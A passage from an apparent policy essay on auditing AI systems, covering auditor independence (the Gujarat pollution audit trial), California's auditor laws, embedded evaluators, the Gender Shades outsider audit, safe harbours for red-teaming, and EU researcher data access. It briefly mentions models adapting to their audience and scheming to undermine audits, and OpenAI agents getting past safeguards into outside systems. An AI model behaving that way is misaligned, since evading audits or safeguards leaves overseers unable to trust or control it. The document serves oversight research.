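It is hard to decide which changes to a system should end its certificate. Accountants have thresholds for which changes matter, but Brundage and colleagues say AI auditors have not agreed on any. A certificate that lapsed with every software update would rarely be valid, while one that lapsed only with a new model would stay valid even after a bank connected its chatbot to customers' accounts. The recruitment firm could avoid this problem by tying its certificate to results, with the certificate lapsing whenever women's monthly shortlisting rate fell below 0.80 of the men's. This would catch changes in the applicants as well as in the program.

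Monthly figures vary by chance. Suppose the program's true rates are 30 per cent for men and 27 per cent for women, a ratio of 0.90. With 100 applicants of each sex a month, the measured ratio would fall below 0.80 in about three months out of ten. With 1,000 of each, it would in about one month out of twenty. A small firm would do better to use a longer period, or to treat a low month as a reason to look more closely.

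### Confidence in a value judgement

All of this assumes there is a fact to be confident about. A pension app might put 8 per cent of each user's pay into savings by default. Users can change the setting with one tap, but hardly any do. Can an auditor give any level of assurance that the app "respects autonomy"?

Assurance levels arguably should not be applied to an audit's moral conclusions. Assurance rises as evidence rules out possible errors, but two auditors could know everything about an app and still disagree about whether it respects users' autonomy. One might say that it does because users can easily choose differently, and the other that it exploits their inertia. More logs would not settle this, because the auditors disagree about what autonomy requires. Giving the verdict a high assurance level, such as AAL-4, would make a moral opinion look as certain as the measurements behind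 it.

Another view is that auditors can give assurance on ethical judgements. They already do so on whether financial accounts are "true and fair", which also requires judgement, because the profession has agreed on criteria. Ethical criteria can be checked too. If the criterion for autonomy is that users know about a setting, can change it in one step and face no penalty for doing so, an auditor can check each part.

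People can also be more or less confident in moral judgements themselves, as William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord argue in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). An app that secretly reversed users' choices would violate their autonomy on any plausible account of autonomy, and an auditor could say so with great confidence.

The second answer is right about the extreme cases and about what auditors can do once they have a criterion. But the first is right that evidence about the app can't show that the criterion is good. The auditor should therefore give a level of assurance only for the factual findings and report the choice of criterion separately, as with fairness. For the pension app, the auditor might give reasonable assurance that users can change the setting in one tap, and add that the app respects autonomy if autonomy only requires that choosing is easy, but perhaps not if it requires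 people to choose actively.

Brundage and colleagues suggest measuring audit quality by giving the same evidence to several auditors and comparing their verdicts. Wide disagreement would show that the verdict depends heavily on who gives it. Agreement would be weaker evidence, since auditors with similar training may make the same mistake.

### Whether auditors can keep up

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI companies to slow the improvement of their models and proposed that outside evaluators check that they had. Chiodo told Krywko that the proposal was "extremely naive" about the work involved. He argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, and that a million documents are useless without access to the people who can explain them.

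Brundage and colleagues warned in January that standards usually take years to update, while AI abilities change within months. They also thought it would be at least a few months before AI systems could scheme in very sophisticated ways to undermine audits. A few months have since passed, and Steinhardt says of models that adapt to their audience, "We don't really know how to solve it as a field."

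How much confidence an audit can support depends partly on when evaluators test the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that outsiders often tested only the final version, shortly before release. The break-in at Hugging Face arose much earlier in development, so even an excellent test of the final version would have come too late. Apollo wants evaluators to work inside the companies during development. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that they try to verify or falsify the developer's specific safety claims, which is easier than judging whether a model is safe in general.

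The best reason for optimism is that auditors can use AI too. No human team could have read the 9.2 million transcripts that Claude reviewed for Anthropic. But Claude was reviewing the work of other Claude models and might share their blind spots, so an outside auditor should repeat part of such a review with a different developer's model.

Auditors can also keep up with AI much better in some audits than in others. They are most likely to fall behind when they look for dangerous new abilities or hidden aims. But most people encounter AI through banks, social media platforms and other companies that use it, says Miriam Vogel of the nonprofit EqualAI in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). An auditor can check whether such a company treats two groups alike by counting its decisions, and needs the same 590 cases per group whether the decisions came from a points table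 or the newest model.

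## Independence: who chooses, pays and oversees the auditor

An auditor with every log and plenty of cases to examine can still report the wrong conclusion if the right one would lose them their biggest client. Accountants call an auditor independent *in fact* if no ties or pressures are distorting their judgement, and independent *in appearance* if a reasonable, informed observer would see no reason to suspect that any are.

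Suppose the woman who audits the recruitment firm is married to its head of sales, and she reports the damaging ratio of 0.70 anyway. She is independent in fact but not in appearance. If she had found a ratio of 0.85, rejected applicants would have had little reason to believe her. An auditor with no ties to the firm who skipped the awkward questions because he liked its founder would be independent in appearance but not in fact.

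Regulators can inspect an auditor's shareholdings and contracts but not their motives, so most independence rules address whether the auditor appears independent. These rules catch many real conflicts of interest, but complying with them shows only that the auditor has none of the prohibited ties.

### What can bend an auditor's judgement

Payment is the most obvious threat to an auditor's independence, especially when the fee depends on the result. A contract can easily rule out such fees. But an auditor paid a flat fee still knows who will decide whether to hire them again, and the hope of repeat work is harder to rule out because no contract needs to mention it.

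Owning shares in the client gives the auditor a direct interest in a favourable report, since a bad one could lower the shares' value. Consulting for the client is also a problem, because the auditor may end up judging their own advice and may earn more from the consulting than from the audit. In 2000, the year before it collapsed in an accounting scandal, Enron paid the accountancy firm Arthur Andersen about $25 million for its audit and about $27 million for other work.

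Familiarity can weaken an auditor's independence even without a financial incentive. Auditors who work alongside a client's staff for months come to trust them and to see problems as they do.

Control of access may matter more in AI than in accounting. A developer usually decides which models, documents and staff an outside evaluator sees, and whether the evaluator can return. Even an evaluator who takes no fee depends on the developer for access to unreleased models, and may worry that a harsh report will lead to less access next time.

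### The Gujarat experiment

Much of the case for auditor independence rests on scandals such as Enron, but pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat also provide good experimental evidence. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year trial covering all 473 plants eligible for audit in two industrial regions. The plants hired and paid their own auditors, who measured pollution three times a year and reported to the state regulator.

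Auditors in this system already needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit a plant for more than three years running, and could lose their certificates for false reports. Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, but a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

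The researchers randomly put about half the plants under a reformed system.

| | Existing system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | Random assignment |
| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central pool, 45,000 rupees on average |
| Re-checks | None that affected the auditor | Another team re-measured a random 20 per cent of readings, unannounced |
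| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29 per cent | About 5 per cent |

Under the existing system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but re-checks found that 59 per cent did. Auditors reported 73 per cent of plants at between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, while re-checks found 19 per cent in that range. Duflo and colleagues infer that auditors were making up numbers that would pass without looking suspicious.

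The reform made auditors about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a reading was within the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution at the plants in the reformed one, so the difference can't come only from the reform attracting more honest people. Some false reporting continued. Auditors in the reformed system reported that 39 per cent of plants were just below the particle limit, while re-checks found 14 per cent there.

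The plants' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28 per cent according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research network to which the economists belong. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the trial, it had disconnected the utilities of about one plant in ten.

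Because the trial tested the reforms as a package, it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. But Duflo and colleagues think some of the reforms would fail alone. For example, if auditors were paid more but their work wasn't re-checked, a plant could still bribe them.

### How far the result carries over to AI

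In the experiment, certificates, a limit on consecutive years and the threat of a ban did not produce honest reports while the plants chose and paid the auditors. This incentive problem is not specific to pollution, but the solution depends on conditions that only some AI audits meet.

Re-checks need something that a second auditor can measure in the same way, such as the shortlisting ratio, since anyone with the recruitment firm's log should get the same answer. Whether the pension app respects autonomy is a matter of judgment, so a bonus for matching a second auditor's opinion would reward auditors for thinking alike. The typical re-check in Gujarat came ten days after the audit. An AI developer might replace a model in that time, so it would have to keep the audited version and its logs.

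Random assignment needs a supply of interchangeable auditors. The trial in Gujarat had 42 audit firms in its first year and 34 in its second. Many companies could competently check hiring tools, so a city could assign these auditors to employers at random. Few organisations can examine a frontier developer's most capable models. Choosing at random among three of them might produce a worse audit than choosing carefully, for example if one has never worked on cybersecurity.

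The plants also cut their emissions because they expected the regulator to act on bad reports. A more honest audit of the letting agency would change little if no authority read it and the agency could keep rejecting families.

The price of almost any audit can help readers judge how thorough it is likely to be. The AstraZeneca audit described earlier took about 2,000 person-hours. A $20,000 fee for work on that scale would come to $10 an hour, and a reader could reasonably doubt that anyone would do all of it.

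### Who should pay

Somebody has to pay the auditor, and every source of money brings its own pressure.

| Who pays | Who would normally choose | What could bend the auditor's judgement | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The auditee | The auditee | The hope of being hired again | Audits of company accounts |
| A pooled fund | Whoever runs the fund | Lobbying by the companies that contribute | The Gujarat experiment |
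| An insurer | The insurer | Indifference to harms that the policy doesn't cover | Joshua Ronen's plan for insurers to hire financial auditors |
| A regulator | The regulator | Politics, tight budgets and the prospect of jobs in the industry | Government bank examiners |
| Philanthropists | The donor or the auditor | The donors' own interests, and dependence on companies for access | METR's early evaluations |

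Insurers have a strong reason to assess risks accurately, because they lose money if they underestimate them. But this incentive covers only harms that lead to claims. If a hiring program ranks a woman's CV 400th, she will probably never learn why, so she won't sue, and an insurer could rationally ignore her. A regulator has a wider remit and legal powers, but may not be able to match the salaries AI companies offer the same experts.

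Donors can pay for audits that no company would commission. METR said it took no payment from developers for its early evaluations, although some gave it free access and computing credits. But donors can also have conflicts of interest. Jaan Tallinn, who has long funded AI safety groups, also led an early investment round in Anthropic.

Defenders of the auditee-pays model argue that it is fair, because the company that creates a risk and profits from it should pay to have it checked. The model is also quick to set up, and most voluntary audits would not happen without it. Defenders add that auditors have reputations to protect. An auditor with 50 clients could lose them all by covering up for one, just as Arthur Andersen lost its clients after the Enron scandal.

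That last argument depends on what clients want from an auditor. A company gains by hiring a strict auditor if investors or customers can tell good audits from bad ones, but by hiring a lenient one if nobody asks for more than a certificate. Duflo and colleagues describe a market of the lenient kind in Gujarat, where a reputation for leniency brought auditors work. They also cite a comparison of two credit-rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

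A company that chooses its own auditor can obtain a misleading clean report even if every auditor is honest. Suppose each auditor has a one in five chance of missing a particular fault, independently of the others. A company that can hire up to five of them in turn, and publish only a clean report, has a 67 per cent chance of getting one. Auditors could prevent this by publicly registering each engagement before it starts, so that readers would notice if a report never appeared.

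These objections are more about who chooses the auditor than who pays, and the two can be separated. When Gujarat extended the reforms across the state in 2015, it used software to assign auditors at random instead of letting companies choose them. According to J-PAL, the companies still pay for the audit, at a fixed cost. This seems the best arrangement for AI systems too, where there are enough competent auditors, because it needs no public money and removes the auditor's incentive to please the client.

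### When one client is too important

Some professions limit the share of its income an auditor may earn from a single client, which leaves the auditor freer to criticise that client. In the United Kingdom, an accountancy firm may not audit a listed company if fees from that company will regularly exceed 10 per cent of the firm's annual income. The limit for unlisted companies is 15 per cent.

If all its clients pay the same fees, an audit firm needs at least ten of them to stay within a 10 per cent cap on income from any one client, and at least seven for a 15 per cent cap. An auditor of hiring tools can easily find that many clients, but one that audits only frontier developers cannot. If one firm audited all six companies that have pledged to hire external auditors, and earned the same from each, every client would supply about 17 per cent of its income.

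If an auditor could earn no more than 10 per cent of its income from any one client, it would need a total income of at least $50 million to take a $5 million contract. The large accountancy firms could easily meet that requirement, but they may also sell consulting to the developers they audit. A strict cap could therefore exclude small specialist firms and favour auditors with a different conflict of interest.

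A better rule for frontier audits would first require each auditor to disclose the share of its income that comes from the developer it audits, then tighten the cap on that share as the number of clients grew. Until then, a guaranteed contract of several years could help, because a developer that can't drop its auditor after one bad report has less leverage over it. The contract should also bar renewal, since an auditor hoping for another contract might soften its findings in the final year.

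### Two California laws

On 9 September 2026, California's governor signed two laws about AI auditors. One of them, *SB 813* (text reproduced by GovBuddy, 2026), lets the state designate trusted auditors as "independent verification organisations". By 1 January 2028, the Government Operations Agency must publish the criteria for designation and the procedures for suspending an organisation, for instance over a conflict of interest or a misleading audit report.

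SB 813 allows a designated organisation to charge the company it assesses "reasonable market rates", but not to accept terms that tie payment to the result. The organisation should also be free of the company's control and not depend on it operationally. These conditions address the crudest form of pressure, but the auditor may still hope for repeat work, because the company chooses who audits it. The agency must "consider" whether an applicant meets the conditions, but this wording doesn't clearly require it to refuse applicants that don't.

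The law explicitly does not require companies to have an audit before developing or operating an AI system in California, so none has to hire one of these organisations. It does give them an incentive to do so, because if someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an auditor examined it under a recognised standard is relevant to the case, though not conclusive.

CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the text of the other law, which requires the agency to open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" audit without registering. To register, auditors must pay a fee and supply information such as their standards and procedures. The register must state that a listing is not an endorsement. An audit is covered if it assesses controls or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. An audit against a company's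 own ethical principles, like AstraZeneca's, would not be covered unless a state law required the company to follow them.

The conduct rules bar a registered auditor from taking on an audit if a financial, business or employment tie would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable pay for the audit doesn't count as such a tie. Auditors may not assess their own work or punish employees who report misconduct, and they must keep their evidence for ten years. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules instead.

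The employment rule became much weaker as the bill went through the legislature. Early drafts barred an auditor from accepting a job with the auditee for 12 months after the audit. A later draft also barred people from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The enacted law bars people from seeking or accepting a job with the auditee only while they are taking part in the audit. It keeps the 12-month wait for former employees only if their work involved material responsibility for, or participation in, the matter under audit.

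Under the enacted rule, an auditor could sign a favourable report on Friday and apply for a job at the company on Monday. The auditor could have that possibility in mind during the audit even if the company offered nothing. The stricter drafts would have made experts hesitate to audit a frontier developer if they might want to join one within a year. US financial regulation puts the burden on the audit firm, which generally can't audit a client for a year if a member of its audit team becomes the client's chief financial officer. California could have adopted a similar rule for senior jobs and left junior staff free to move.

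### Whether the laws came too early

Industry groups opposed both bills as premature. The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft and the accountancy firm EY, wrote to SB 813's author two weeks before the governor signed the bill. It argued that California should not start designating auditors before deciding which uses of AI need an outside audit, and that official approval might entrench poor methods while auditing methods are still developing. The group also pointed out that the bill required no minimum experience, recognised accreditation or independent validation of an auditor's methods, although a state designation would impress customers and courts.

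The alliance also doubted that audits would stay voluntary, because once courts can consider an audit, companies may feel they need one as a defence. The alliance preferred impact assessments and risk management programmes, which companies already use.

The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed AB 1405, made a similar case at a hearing reported by Citizen Portal, warning that a register without clear standards would "breed distrust". The head of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, told the same hearing that business depends on audited accounts and that registered auditors could give people similar confidence in AI.

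Supporters have a good argument for acting before standards mature. Companies are already hiring AI auditors, and Illinois will require large frontier developers to do so, so waiting would leave the first auditors without any rules. The agency also has until 2028 to write its criteria and until 2029 to open the register. In financial auditing, too, the legal requirement came before the professional associations.

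The alliance's preferred tools also have a weakness, because companies normally carry out their own impact assessments. After OpenAI's agents got past the company's safeguards and into outside computer systems, MLex (2026) observed that policymakers increasingly didn't want AI companies to assess themselves.

The objection has more force against SB 813 than against AB 1405. To recognise an organisation as an expert in assessing AI risk, the state needs some idea of what good assessment looks like, and SB 813 leaves the agency to work that out. The agency must consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies, who know the subject well but may later face the auditors they help to select. The state can set rules of conduct, as AB 1405 does, without this knowledge. For example, it can forbid an auditor to hold shares in a language model's developer without first settling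 how to test the model.

### Who checks the auditors

After Enron, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which put the auditors of public companies under a new nonprofit body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The board decides which firms may audit public companies, inspects samples of their work, and can investigate and fine them. In its 2023 inspections, about 46 per cent of the audits it reviewed had a serious deficiency, usually too little evidence for the auditor's opinion. The board tends to pick riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Even so, it still finds many deficiencies in an old profession with licences, exams and detailed standards.

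*Outsider Oversight* (Raji et al., 2022) proposes a comparable oversight board for AI auditors. Such a board could do for AI audits what the re-checks did in Gujarat. It might pick one hiring audit in ten, obtain the original log and recalculate the ratio. For audits that rest on judgement, it could at least check whether the auditor did the interviews and tests described in the report.

AB 1405 creates only part of such a system. The agency may investigate an auditor after receiving a report of misconduct, and it can remove the auditor from the register or refer the case to the state's attorney general. But the law provides for no routine inspections. An auditor who skips much of the work may go undetected unless a colleague reports it, since the auditee has little reason to complain about a favourable conclusion. Because evidence must be kept for ten years, random re-checks would be possible,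 and the agency could try to add them through its power to write further regulations.

In 2025 the agency estimated that an earlier version of the register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). If 50 auditors registered and their fees covered the full cost, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year. A large accountancy firm could easily afford this, but a university group that audits two hiring tools a year would probably stop. A levy on the audited companies, like the one that funds most of the US accounting board's work, would keep this cost off small auditors.

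Other states are interested in similar schemes, and Virginia's HB 797 also concerns independent verification organisations. If each state wrote its own criteria, a developer might look for the most lenient state, just as plants in Gujarat looked for lenient auditors.

### An auditor who used to work there

Suppose an engineer helped build the recruitment firm's ranking program, left, and now works for a company that audits hiring tools. Should she audit her old employer?

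If she left eight months ago, AB 1405 would forbid her new employer to assign her to an audit of the program. That ban would no longer apply if she had left 14 months ago. The law also forbids a registered auditor ever to evaluate its own work, which would clearly stop her if she were now a self-employed auditor. It's less clear whether the rule covers work an employee did for a previous employer. If she had kept shares in the recruitment firm, the rule on financial ties should disqualify her however long ago she left.

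The law's 12-month rule is only a rough guide to whether an auditor is impartial. An auditor who left the firm 14 months ago may still feel defensive about the program's penalty for gaps in a CV if it was her idea, or she might have left after a quarrel and be looking for faults. Someone who ran the firm's payroll until last month, on the other hand, probably has no stake in the program, and the rule lets that person take part.

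Former employees are also useful, because they know which records exist and which official procedures staff ignore. The audit team can get most of that benefit by interviewing the engineer as a witness. She could tell them where to find the pre-launch tests, and someone with no stake in the result could decide what the tests show. If she is one of the few people who understand the program, she might join the team for technical work only, as long as the report discloses her earlier role and a colleague checks her conclusions.

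### Auditors stationed inside the company

In December 2026 Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who also authored AB 1405, introduced a more ambitious bill, the *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). Under the bill, the state would assign embedded evaluators to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. Developers would also have to assess their models for catastrophic risk before using them internally or releasing them.

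Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, endorses the bill, expecting legislators to fix its technical problems, and reports that the state's attorney general is a co-sponsor. Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also welcomed it. A draft federal law described in Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) could still block it by overriding state laws on the development of AI models for three years, but nobody has formally introduced the draft.

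Embedded evaluators may struggle to stay independent because they need to work closely with the people they judge. They eat in the same canteen as the engineers and may come to admire them. After the 2008 crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which stationed examiners inside large banks, asked the finance professor David Beim to review its supervision. He found that supervisors had been too deferential to the banks. Duflo and colleagues mention a psychological argument that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Their own results are more hopeful, since the same auditors reported more honestly when their incentives changed.

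Having the state assign evaluators would improve on the voluntary arrangements of 2026, in which developers choose their evaluators and can decline to invite them back. Evaluators could still become too familiar with the companies they assess, so the state should also move them between companies. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at power plants but limits each one to seven years at a site. AI companies change faster than power plants, and one or two years might be enough for an evaluator to learn how a developer works without losing independence.

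Job offers from developers are a more serious problem. A developer could offer an evaluator several times a public salary, and a rule like AB 1405's would let the evaluator start work there the day after the posting ended. A ban of a year or more on taking such jobs makes more sense for embedded evaluators than for people who audit a hiring tool for three weeks, because embedded evaluators have longer to become friendly with a future employer and see more information that a rival would pay for. The state would have to pay them enough to make the wait acceptable.

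Even if the state assigned the evaluator, the company would still control the evaluator's access. It could provide a desk and a badge but disclose only half of its projects. To be independent in practice, the evaluator needs a right to see the full list of projects, and someone outside the company needs the power to act when a manager refuses access.

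## Audits made without the company's permission

In an outsider audit, a third party examines a system without the company's cooperation. The auditor usually tests the system as an ordinary customer or collects evidence from the people it affects. The auditor therefore doesn't depend on the consent of the company's managers, whereas even an embedded evaluator sees only what they agree to show. The company also can't choose who sets the questions, cancel the work or edit the report.

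Affected people can also start such an audit themselves. The letting agency is unlikely to commission a test using the matched letters suggested earlier, but a tenants' group could send them without waiting for a regulator to act.

### The Gender Shades study

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the best-known outsider audit of AI, tested programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Buolamwini and Gebru noticed that about 80 per cent or more of the people in two existing sets of test photographs had lighter skin, so a program could score well overall and still do badly on people with darker skin. They collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and a dermatologist classified each person's skin type on a six-point scale. In April and May 2017 they tested programs sold by Microsoft, IBM and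 the Chinese company Megvii, whose product is called Face++.

IBM's program got 12.1 per cent of all the faces wrong. It was wrong about 34.7 per cent of the darker-skinned women (about 94 of 271) but only about one of the 385 lighter-skinned men. The other two programs also did worst on darker-skinned women.

Buolamwini and Gebru checked whether photo quality explained the gap, since the European portraits tended to be sharper. They looked separately at the South African portraits, which were consistent in quality and included people with a wide range of skin types. The pattern held, and in those portraits Microsoft's program misclassified only darker-skinned women.

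Gebru worked at Microsoft Research when the study came out, so it wasn't fully independent. But the portraits are public, so anyone can repeat the test instead of relying on her impartiality.

### How the named companies responded

On 19 December 2017, the researchers sent IBM, Microsoft and Megvii a version of the paper with the company names removed. They published the names in February 2018. IBM released a new version of its program 66 days after the December notice, Microsoft after 189 days and Megvii after 190. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019).

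| Company | Named in 2018? | Errors on lighter-skinned men, 2017 | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Errors on darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | Not tested | 31.4% |

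The named companies also made fewer errors overall, so they became fairer without becoming less accurate. It's harder to tell how much of the improvement came from being named. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving too, and two companies make a poor control group. Buolamwini was also assessing the effect of her own work. Still, IBM and Microsoft both referred to the study when they announced their updates, so it probably led to a good part of the improvement.

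Later work showed that the improvement was narrow. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 algorithms, mostly on a different task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. An audit against one ethical criterion can also lead a company to violate another. IBM tried to fix its data problem with a collection of Flickr photographs whose subjects had never agreed to appear in a face recognition dataset.

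The study influenced policy as well as products. Legislators and civil rights groups cited it in campaigns against police use of face recognition. In June 2020, during protests over racial injustice, IBM left the face recognition market, and Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling the technology to the police, at least temporarily. The protests were the more immediate cause, but the study had given campaigners figures to use.

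### The argument for outsider oversight

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) argues that policymakers have concentrated too much on audits that companies run or commission. A company's own auditors tend to look for problems that would trouble its customers or regulators. The customers for a policing tool are police forces, and the people they stop may want something quite different from the tool. Hired auditors can be constrained too. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, commissioned an audit that reviewed the documentation for one assessment but did not independently test the company's data or models. Readers had to sign a confidentiality agreement to see the results.

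Government testing alone is not enough. According to Raji and colleagues, NIST had tested face recognition programs for years without measuring differences between demographic groups, and began measuring them only after the Gender Shades audit.

They therefore want the law to support outside audits as well as permit them. They compared 13 audit schemes, in fields ranging from nursing homes to organic food, and found that all gave auditors some access to confidential information. For AI, they suggest that an oversight board could vet journalists, law firms and public interest groups as well as academics. Vetted auditors would get "mediated access". For example, they might send test cases to the company's model through a controlled interface without receiving the model itself.

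The paper also proposes a national system for reporting harm from algorithms, so that complaints help decide what to audit. Complaints about US nursing homes predicted the results of later inspections. But people in poorer areas are less likely to complain about some local problems, so a system that relied on complaints alone would neglect those areas. Most of this evidence comes from other industries, and the paper acknowledges that its selection is incomplete.

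### Involving the people at risk

An outside auditor can ignore the people an AI system affects as easily as the company can. In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) identified 438 people at 189 organisations who worked on AI audits or related matters, surveyed 152 people and interviewed leading practitioners. Of the 46 auditors who answered a question about involving the people most at risk of harm, 19 said it was critical. Only two linked to a document showing that they had done so.

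Confidentiality agreements may explain some of the missing evidence. The survey also focused on professional auditors, mostly in the US and Europe, and didn't systematically include community-led audits. But the interviews suggest a real problem. The head of internal audit at a social media company described many pleasant workshops with sticky notes and said, "I've never seen any of that translate into model and into code".

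Involving affected people is most useful before testing begins. A parent returning to work, for example, could tell someone auditing a recruitment firm to look at gaps in employment, which an auditor who only swapped the names on CVs would miss. Costanza-Chock and colleagues recommend paying for this involvement. They also want companies to tell people when an algorithm makes decisions about them, because a rejected applicant may not otherwise know there was an algorithm to audit.

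### What outsiders can't see, and how companies can stop them

Outsiders usually have only black-box access. Buolamwini and Gebru showed that the programs failed but could only suggest why, because the companies hadn't disclosed their training data. Outsiders also often can't see who has used a system or what happened to those people.

Companies can withdraw even this limited access. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) describes how Twitter, now X, withdrew its free data service for academics in 2023. A year later, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool researchers used to follow posts on its platforms.

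Many companies' terms of service forbid fake accounts and automated data collection, which are often the only practical ways to test a platform. Researchers at New York University asked volunteers to install a tool that recorded the political advertisements Facebook showed them. Facebook told the researchers to stop, and in 2021 it disabled their accounts. The German group AlgorithmWatch ended a similar study of Instagram after what it regarded as a legal threat.

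In the United States, researchers have also feared prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law. A federal court ruled in 2020 that researchers studying discrimination by algorithms do not break this law just by breaking a website's terms. But a journalist who audits algorithms told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that the law was still a concern in this work. A company can also sue for breach of contract, which may deter a small group with no lawyer.

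Companies may also dispute the findings. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46 per cent for darker-skinned women on its own version of the Gender Shades test, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17 per cent. IBM had counted only results with a confidence score above 99 per cent, which left out the cases where mistakes were most likely.

An outside auditor and a company can both be right if they measure fairness differently. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that a program for predicting reoffending wrongly labelled Black defendants as high risk more often than white ones. The program's developer, Northpointe, replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Suppose that in each of two groups of 100 people, 60 per cent of those labelled high risk and 30 per cent of those labelled low risk reoffend. If the program labels 50 people high risk in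 one group and 20 in the other, it wrongly flags 20 of the 55 people who don't reoffend in the first group (36 per cent), but only 8 of 64 in the second (12.5 per cent). Auditors who choose a fairness measure without the company should expect this kind of reply and report the other measure too.

### Safe harbours for good-faith research

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies for two commitments to protect outside researchers who follow agreed rules. Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue researchers who test its system in good faith, protect people's privacy and report dangerous flaws responsibly. A technical safe harbour protects the same researchers from losing their accounts, for instance by having an independent body approve them in advance or by letting them appeal.

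The second promise matters because a safety test often looks like misuse. A researcher who checks whether a chatbot will write racist rental ads has to ask it for them, and an automated system may ban the account before the test is finished.

Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the anti-hacking law. But at a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), the lawyer Harley Geiger pointed out that the law needed to explicitly cover tests for bias and other harmful outputs. Ethical audits therefore largely lack explicit protection. A company's voluntary promise of protection would help, but the company could withdraw it if the findings were embarrassing.

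### The EU's right to data

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act obliges companies to give researchers access to their data. The Act regulates online platforms of every size, but this duty applies only to platforms and search engines that reach at least 45 million people in the EU each month, about a tenth of the population. Researchers' access is separate from the audits that these companies must commission themselves.

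| | Article 40(12) | Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Public, such as posts anyone can view | Non-public, such as records of how a platform profiles users |
| Who can ask | Researchers who meet the Act's conditions, including those at non-profit groups | Researchers whom a national regulator has vetted |
| Who handles the request | The company | The regulator where the company is based, most often Ireland's |

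To get non-public data, researchers must show that they need it to study a "systemic risk" in the EU, such as a threat to elections or to children. They must also be independent of commercial interests and submit plans for protecting the data. They must apply separately for each platform. *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) argues that because the Act never defines "data", platforms can interpret it narrowly as ready-made, anonymised statistics.

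By mid-September 2026, regulators had not approved any requests for non-public data, according to a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS that Bruns (2026) reports in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*. Companies also handled requests for public data in very different ways. The European Commission can fine companies up to 6 per cent of their worldwide turnover for refusals, according to Peers (2026) in *Digital Services Act*. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

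On 31 August 2026 the Commission brought ChatGPT under these rules as a very large search engine. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) notes that the duties, including data access, apply to ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users. A researcher could therefore ask how ChatGPT selects news sources before an election, but may have no right to learn how it ranks CVs for an employer. The recruitment firm and the letting agency are far too small to have these duties.

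### Is independence worth more than access?

Supporters of outsider audits favor auditors with no ties to the company, because a company that controls the questions can steer even an honest auditor away from a problem. Supporters of privileged access, such as Casper and colleagues, reply that an independent auditor with too little access will miss the problem too. In the tampering experiment described earlier, an auditor who saw only yes-or-no answers did no better than guessing.

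Whether an outside or a hired auditor is more credible depends largely on what the report concludes. Readers need very little trust in an outsider who finds a fault that anyone can reproduce. A hired auditor who criticises a client is also believable, because the auditor gains nothing by it. Credibility is harder to judge when a report finds nothing wrong.

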